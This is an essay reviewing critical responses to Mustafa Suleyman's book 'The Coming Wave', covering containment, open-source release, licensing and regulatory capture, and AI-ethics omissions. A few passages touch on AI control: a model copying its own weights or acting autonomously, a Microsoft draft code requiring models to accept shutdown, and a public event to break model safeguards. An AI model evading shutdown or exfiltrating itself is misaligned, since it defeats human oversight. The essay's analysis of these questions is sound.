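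Mitcham and Fuchs have a broader doubt, which this reply doesn't address. They accept that lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to act on the sixth and seventh steps, which concern governments and alliances. But they can't imagine either power serving as the model for a global system, or any institution being able to detect and stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. They wonder whether Suleyman is himself guilty of pessimism aversion. The charge has some merit, since he spends most of the book explaining why containment won't happen and then says, in a line that *Book review* quotes, "temperamentally I remain an optimist."

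### Too alarming, or too vague?

Captain Brad Worley (2024), an American Air Force officer who reviewed the book for Air University, thought it overstated the threat. He found Suleyman's worst cases plausible, such as states that watch everyone and companies as powerful as the East India Company. But he complained that Suleyman overlooks the possibility that people will gradually adapt to the technology, and that his counterarguments are too weak to balance the "alarmist tone". He called most, if not all, of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and bureaucracy, though he accepted them as a starting point for discussion.

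Worley's point about gradual adaptation is a good one, and Suleyman gives it only a sentence. Otherwise, Worley gives little support for his claim that the threat is overstated. His main argument is that the future is hard to predict, but that also means the threat could be greater than Suleyman says. When Worley asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether it agreed with the book, it replied that it could give no definite yes or no, which he took as an example of the guardrails Suleyman wants. The book's sales show that he was wrong to predict it would struggle to find readers outside technology circles.

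The LessWrong reviewer had nearly the opposite complaint. He found the book calmer than its most frightening sentences, "vague about what failure looks like", and its advice "likely too ordinary" for the size of the problem. Suleyman writes of a threat to nation-states and, much later, of a risk to the whole species, and these call for different precautions. In the first chapter, Suleyman defines failure as technology that damages lives, fills societies with harm or makes them ungovernable, but that covers everything from a bad decade to extinction, so the criticism stands. Whether readers find the book too mild or alarmist will depend on how bad a failure they picture.

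The reviewer also says he had to guess what containment means from the measures Suleyman recommends. That criticism is too harsh, since the glossary defines the term, but he is right that Suleyman says little about which rules would be easiest to enforce. The book's nine questions help readers judge how containable a technology is, but not which rules to choose. The reviewer counts only one sentence on keeping AI systems from improving themselves or acting autonomously. Suleyman recommends limits on copying a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, but doesn't explain how anyone could stop a capable model from copying its own. He also hopes developers will learn from their failures, as airlines learn from crashes, which assumes that the early failures will be small enough to survive.

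The same reviewer challenged Suleyman's fear that mass unemployment would deprive states of tax revenue. The reviewer pointed out that many governments coped with a sudden loss of jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, at least for a year, and that a huge AI workforce would create wealth for them to tax. That would help only governments able to tax that wealth, and a country without large AI companies of its own might have little to tax.

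## What did AI-ethics, accelerationist and conservative critics object to?

Other critics worried more about who would be in charge if containment worked, and about which harms the book leaves out, than about whether containment could work. They ranged from a mathematician who admired the book to a conservative magazine that saw it as a bid for monopoly. Several of their objections contradict each other.

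### The women the book left out

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, reviewed the book for the Washington Post in *We can't stop AI, but here's how we might shape its effects* (2023). He called its suggestions "remarkably broad and balanced" and limited his complaints to one paragraph near the end. He wrote that Suleyman takes exponential progress for granted, underplays the human toll of building AI, and advertises his own efforts to raise the alarm while omitting many people who had been doing so for years. He found it "particularly egregious" that the book doesn't mention or cite any of the women in a recent Rolling Stone article.

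That article, *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) by Lorena O'Neil, came out about three weeks before the book. It profiles five researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI does now:

- Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI group. She and six colleagues warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up prejudice from the text they learn from. Google wanted its employees' names off the paper, and in late 2020 Gebru lost her job. She says the company fired her, and Google says she resigned.
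- Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-detection software noticed her only when she put on a white mask. She and Gebru then showed that such systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, against 0.8% for white men.
- Safiya Noble typed "Black girls" into Google while looking for activities for her daughter and nieces, and got racist pornography. Her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression* is about how search engines reinforce racism.
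- Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's ethics team, which found that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white women's faces over those of people of colour. Elon Musk eliminated the team after he bought the company.
- Seeta Peña Gangadharan, of the London School of Economics, warned that automated decisions about housing, loans and welfare could shut out people who are already marginalised, and that they would have no way to refuse them.

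O'Neil also describes the kind of harm to people that Giansiracusa had in mind. Moderators in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, watched videos of murder, rape and child abuse to teach ChatGPT what counts as explicit content.

None of the five women appears in the *Select bibliography* on *The Coming Wave*'s website. This supports Giansiracusa's charge but doesn't prove it, because a select bibliography leaves out much of what a book's notes cite. Suleyman and Bhaskar did not ignore AI's critics altogether, since the list includes Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, on the technology's politics and environmental impact, and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

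Suleyman and Bhaskar didn't ignore bias either. Their chapter on AI describes an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model. Given the words "the white man worked as", it continued with police officer, judge, prosecutor and president. For a Black man it produced "a pimp". O'Neil uses the same experiment to explain what worried Gebru. So the omission is mostly one of credit and emphasis. In a later chapter, Suleyman complains that people discuss algorithmic bias, biological risk and drone warfare in separate silos. He wants to unite those conversations under containment, and he could easily have started by naming the people who had led the one on bias.

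Suleyman's fourth step asks critics to help build the technology. He and Bhaskar write that "credible critics must be practitioners," but Gebru and Chowdhury were practitioners at two of the most influential technology companies, and neither kept her position. Suleyman should have recognised the problem from his own failed attempts to bring outside oversight to DeepMind. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he told 80,000 Hours. A critic employed by a company can change its products only for as long as the company tolerates her, so the fourth step depends heavily on the outside audits in the second.

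The bigger disagreement is about priorities. O'Neil's article doesn't mention Suleyman. It criticizes the "AI Doomers", prominent men in the industry who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the best known of them, told her that bias needs urgent attention but that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat. Buolamwini answers that lives are at stake now because institutions rely too much on flawed systems. Suleyman falls somewhere between them. He gives superintelligence little space, as Buolamwini would prefer, but his most vivid examples are disasters that haven't happened, whereas O'Neil reports two wrongful arrests that followed false facial matches.

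### A builder who wants rules for builders

Chowdhury was suspicious of how AI executives talk about danger. As she paraphrased them, they say they are building something that could kill everyone and that only they are skilled enough to deal with it. She called this "insane." Suleyman invites the same suspicion because he and Bhaskar propose that only "responsible certified developers" should produce the most advanced AI systems, DNA synthesisers and quantum computers. When the book came out, he was running a company that would presumably have expected to qualify.

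Self-interest needn't involve dishonesty. A licence brings costs, such as risk assessments, record-keeping and monitoring, that a company with a billion dollars can afford but a small rival may not. A rule can therefore benefit both the public and the companies already in the market, and an executive who sincerely supports it will still profit.

When 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman about open-source AI, systems whose code or trained weights anyone may download and change, he argued for limits on future releases and then acknowledged "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He hoped other people would make the argument too. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed with him and pointed out that he himself didn't run an AI company.

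The usual defence, which the Kirkus reviewer made, is that insiders know the danger best. In the book's third chapter, Suleyman presents this as a duty, writing that the unpredictability of technology doesn't let technologists "off the hook" because it is up to them more than anyone to face the problem. His inside knowledge is a good reason to listen to him about what AI systems can do, but a weaker reason to trust him on who should be allowed to build them. Insiders also miss things. Buolamwini was a student when she noticed that the software couldn't detect her face, and Noble was outside the industry when she investigated Google's search results.

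Suleyman's statements and actions are mixed evidence on whether he only wanted to hobble competitors. In his favour, he told 80,000 Hours that it was "actually good" that Llama 2, Meta's free language model, was available. An executive with that sole aim would have had good reason to attack it. The book also contains proposals that would cost large AI companies money. Suleyman and Bhaskar note that the United States taxes labour at an average of 25% but equipment and software at only 5%, and they suggest shifting the burden towards capital, perhaps by paying the public a fixed portion of each company's value as a dividend.

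One point against Suleyman is that he was racing towards the systems he wanted to restrict. He told 80,000 Hours that he worried about models two, three or perhaps four orders of magnitude beyond those of 2023. In the same answer, he said Inflection would be training models 100 times larger than the current frontier within eighteen months. That is two orders of magnitude, so by his own figures his company would have reached the lower end of that range by early 2025. He did say that Inflection was avoiding the two capabilities that worried him most, autonomy and self-improvement.

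Suleyman has since moved to Microsoft, which in September 2026 published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This fits what Suleyman wrote in 2023, and it puts revenue at risk, because customers pay for completed tasks. But Microsoft wrote the rules for itself, had not yet used them in training, and intends a revised version to guide development only from 2027. The book calls for outside verification and binding law, so by its standard a voluntary code is a small part of containment. The draft shows that Microsoft shares Suleyman's stated priorities, but not whether it would keep to them if a competitor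 didn't.

### Should powerful models be open?

Giansiracusa called Suleyman's position on open source "questionable". He wrote that many experts believe distributing AI systems widely is the best way to find and fix their problems.

This works well for ordinary software. Thousands of programmers inspect the code, someone finds a flaw, and users install the corrected version. It works less well for a dangerous AI model, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a researcher discovers that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, the developer can use that finding to improve the next model, but anyone who has the old one can keep it.

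Companies can also let outsiders examine a model without releasing it. O'Neil reports that in August 2023 Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, helped to run an event at which thousands of members of the public tried to break the safeguards of models from eight developers. Participants didn't need their own copies of the models, but they did need the companies' cooperation. A company can withdraw that cooperation, which is the strongest argument for Giansiracusa's position. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, takes the point further and warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they are "unable to meaningfully inspect, adapt, or control".

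Suleyman's position is narrower than Giansiracusa's summary suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that he objected to "naive open source" continuing through every future generation of models. He didn't think Llama 2 had materially raised the risk of catastrophe, because the dangerous information was already on the web. He also thought developers could remove knowledge about weapons from a model before releasing it, and that putting it back would be hard, though he wasn't completely sure. Wiblin worried that if everyone gets used to free release while models are harmless, it will be difficult to stop when they no longer are.

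Suleyman was less consistent about whether anyone could enforce a limit. He accepted a critic's comparison of enforcement to trying to stop the rain by catching it in your hands. But that same week he was far more relaxed with Axios, saying that even a completely open-source model would run on an internet that is "quite a well-policed environment". If that were true, open release would hardly be the threat he described to Wiblin. The rain comparison seems more accurate, because people can run a downloaded model on their own machines, where policing the internet has little effect.

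Restricting open models has also become harder since 2023, because many now come from China. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* reports that open Chinese models accounted for up to 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025, by the firm's count with OpenRouter, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. The firm invests in technology companies and wants American policy to favour open models, so it has a stake in the argument. Still, an American licensing law would not remove Chinese models from anyone's computer, so Suleyman would first need the treaty he proposes.

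*Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of openness, with more openness for models that have passed a rigorous risk assessment. This proposal is compatible with what Suleyman told 80,000 Hours and with Giansiracusa's wish for outside scrutiny, at least for the models that pass.

### Censorship and political opponents

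Shapiro said he didn't like the sound of Suleyman's acceptance of "real censorship" across borders, though he didn't know exactly what Suleyman meant. He took it as a hint that the United States might have to coerce other countries.

The surrounding proposals suggest that Suleyman mainly means technical knowledge. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that sharing knowledge "should no longer be the default" in research, and they want providers of AI services to check who their customers are, as banks do. Withholding instructions for making a virus is very different from censoring a newspaper, and governments already keep weapons designs secret. But Suleyman never clearly distinguishes the two. He goes much further in the chapter on the dilemma, where he discusses how frightened publics might accept a surveillance state and warns that controlling technology ultimately means "the ability to control the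 people and societies behind it". A reader could fairly ask what in his own programme would prevent that.

The American Conservative's *Can Populists Be Allowed Access to A.I.?* (2024) is much more hostile. The reviewer argues that Suleyman wants regulators to give Silicon Valley capitalists like him a monopoly over AI and genetic engineering and to keep both from "bad actors", a category that supposedly includes populists. The reviewer lists Brexiteers, the *gilets jaunes* protesters in France, and QAnon, which he takes to mean Trump voters.

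The book doesn't support this reading. Suleyman discusses populism in a chapter about why states have become fragile, where he blames social resentment largely on inequality. His examples of bad actors are people like Mexican drug cartels, North Korean hackers and the next Ted Kaczynski, the American who killed people with mail bombs. The reviewer has joined two separate arguments. He also claims that Suleyman reserves the name *Homo technologicus* for a gifted few, leaving everyone else "less than fully human", but Suleyman applies it to the whole species.

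There is a better objection that doesn't depend on these mistakes. Suleyman's definition of containment includes denying access to harmful actors, so some official has to decide who is harmful, and the next official may decide differently. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models, which supports the objection in a way the magazine didn't expect. Control of the technology went to whoever had won the election, populist or not, so people of any party have reason to want narrow powers and a right of appeal.

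The American Conservative also argues that licensing trusted experts doesn't make them careful, and blames the COVID-19 pandemic on a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but Suleyman would accept the general point. He describes leaks of SARS from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, and a leaking pipe at a British institute in 2007 that caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease costing £147 million.

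In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, praised the book as a major contribution. Unlike the American Conservative, he welcomed a stronger state, but he worried that open societies may be unable to produce one. AI and digital media both spread power widely, and digital media pass information between private groups without creating a public sphere where citizens can argue and decide. The technology therefore weakens the legitimacy of anyone who tries to govern it. Gardels concluded that renewing democratic institutions matters more than anything else.

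Suleyman's ten steps include reforming governments and building popular movements, but they come sixth and ninth. Gardels has a good case for moving them up, since a licensing office that half the country considers illegitimate won't last. He doesn't explain how to renew democracy quickly enough, and Suleyman's forecast of human-level AI within three years left very little time.

### The accelerationist alternative

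Accelerationists, often known online as e/acc, think faster technological progress is good and that attempts to slow it do more harm than the technology itself. Their best-known statement from the period is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, published in October 2023, the month after the book came out. It presents a rival view but is not a review of Suleyman's book.

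Andreessen argues that technology is the main source of growth and that growth is the source of nearly everything people value. He thinks slowing AI will lead to deaths from disease, accidents and war that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. His list of the enemies of progress includes the precautionary principle, "tech ethics", the idea of existential risk, monopolies, and regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. From this point of view, containment is a mistake that would cause deaths, and licences for AI developers would benefit the largest of them.

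Suleyman agrees with more of this than the word "containment" suggests. He opposes a moratorium, and he and Bhaskar write that "standstill in itself spells disaster", because populations will shrink and age while demand for lithium, cobalt and graphite rises by 500% by 2030. They estimate that just maintaining living standards would probably require global productivity to improve two- to threefold. They also consider treating stagnation as a third pole of the dilemma, alongside catastrophe and dystopia.

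Suleyman and Bhaskar disagree with Andreessen about what happens when everyone has the technology. Andreessen expects the benefits of wide access to far exceed the harms. Suleyman thinks a few people with engineered pathogens could do enough harm to outweigh a great many beneficial uses. Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and Suleyman's tax and safety proposals would be easier to judge if he had estimated how much delay they would cause. But neither man estimates the probability of an engineered pandemic, and without that estimate Andreessen can't show that faster development would save more lives than it would take.

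### Objections that exclude each other

All these critics distrust concentrated power, but they disagree about what to do about it. Suleyman shares some of their distrust and describes the largest companies as "empires of a sort". The American Conservative argues that men like Suleyman should be among the first people containment restricts. Andreessen wants the government to leave such men alone and let competitors discipline them. The five women in O'Neil's article have called for regulation for years, which puts them closer to Suleyman than to Andreessen, even though he left them out.

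The critics also disagree about open release. It would break up the monopoly that the American Conservative's reviewer fears, but he also wants society to do everything in its power to stop amateurs from engineering life in their basements, and a capable open model might help them. He therefore faces the dilemma the book describes, even though he rejects the book. Chowdhury and Giansiracusa want outsiders to be able to take systems apart, but openness alone wouldn't raise a Kenyan moderator's wages or make a landlord's software fair. If governments added those demands to the licences Suleyman proposes, they would meet much of the ethicists' complaint, but they would also give Andreessen another reason to oppose licensing.
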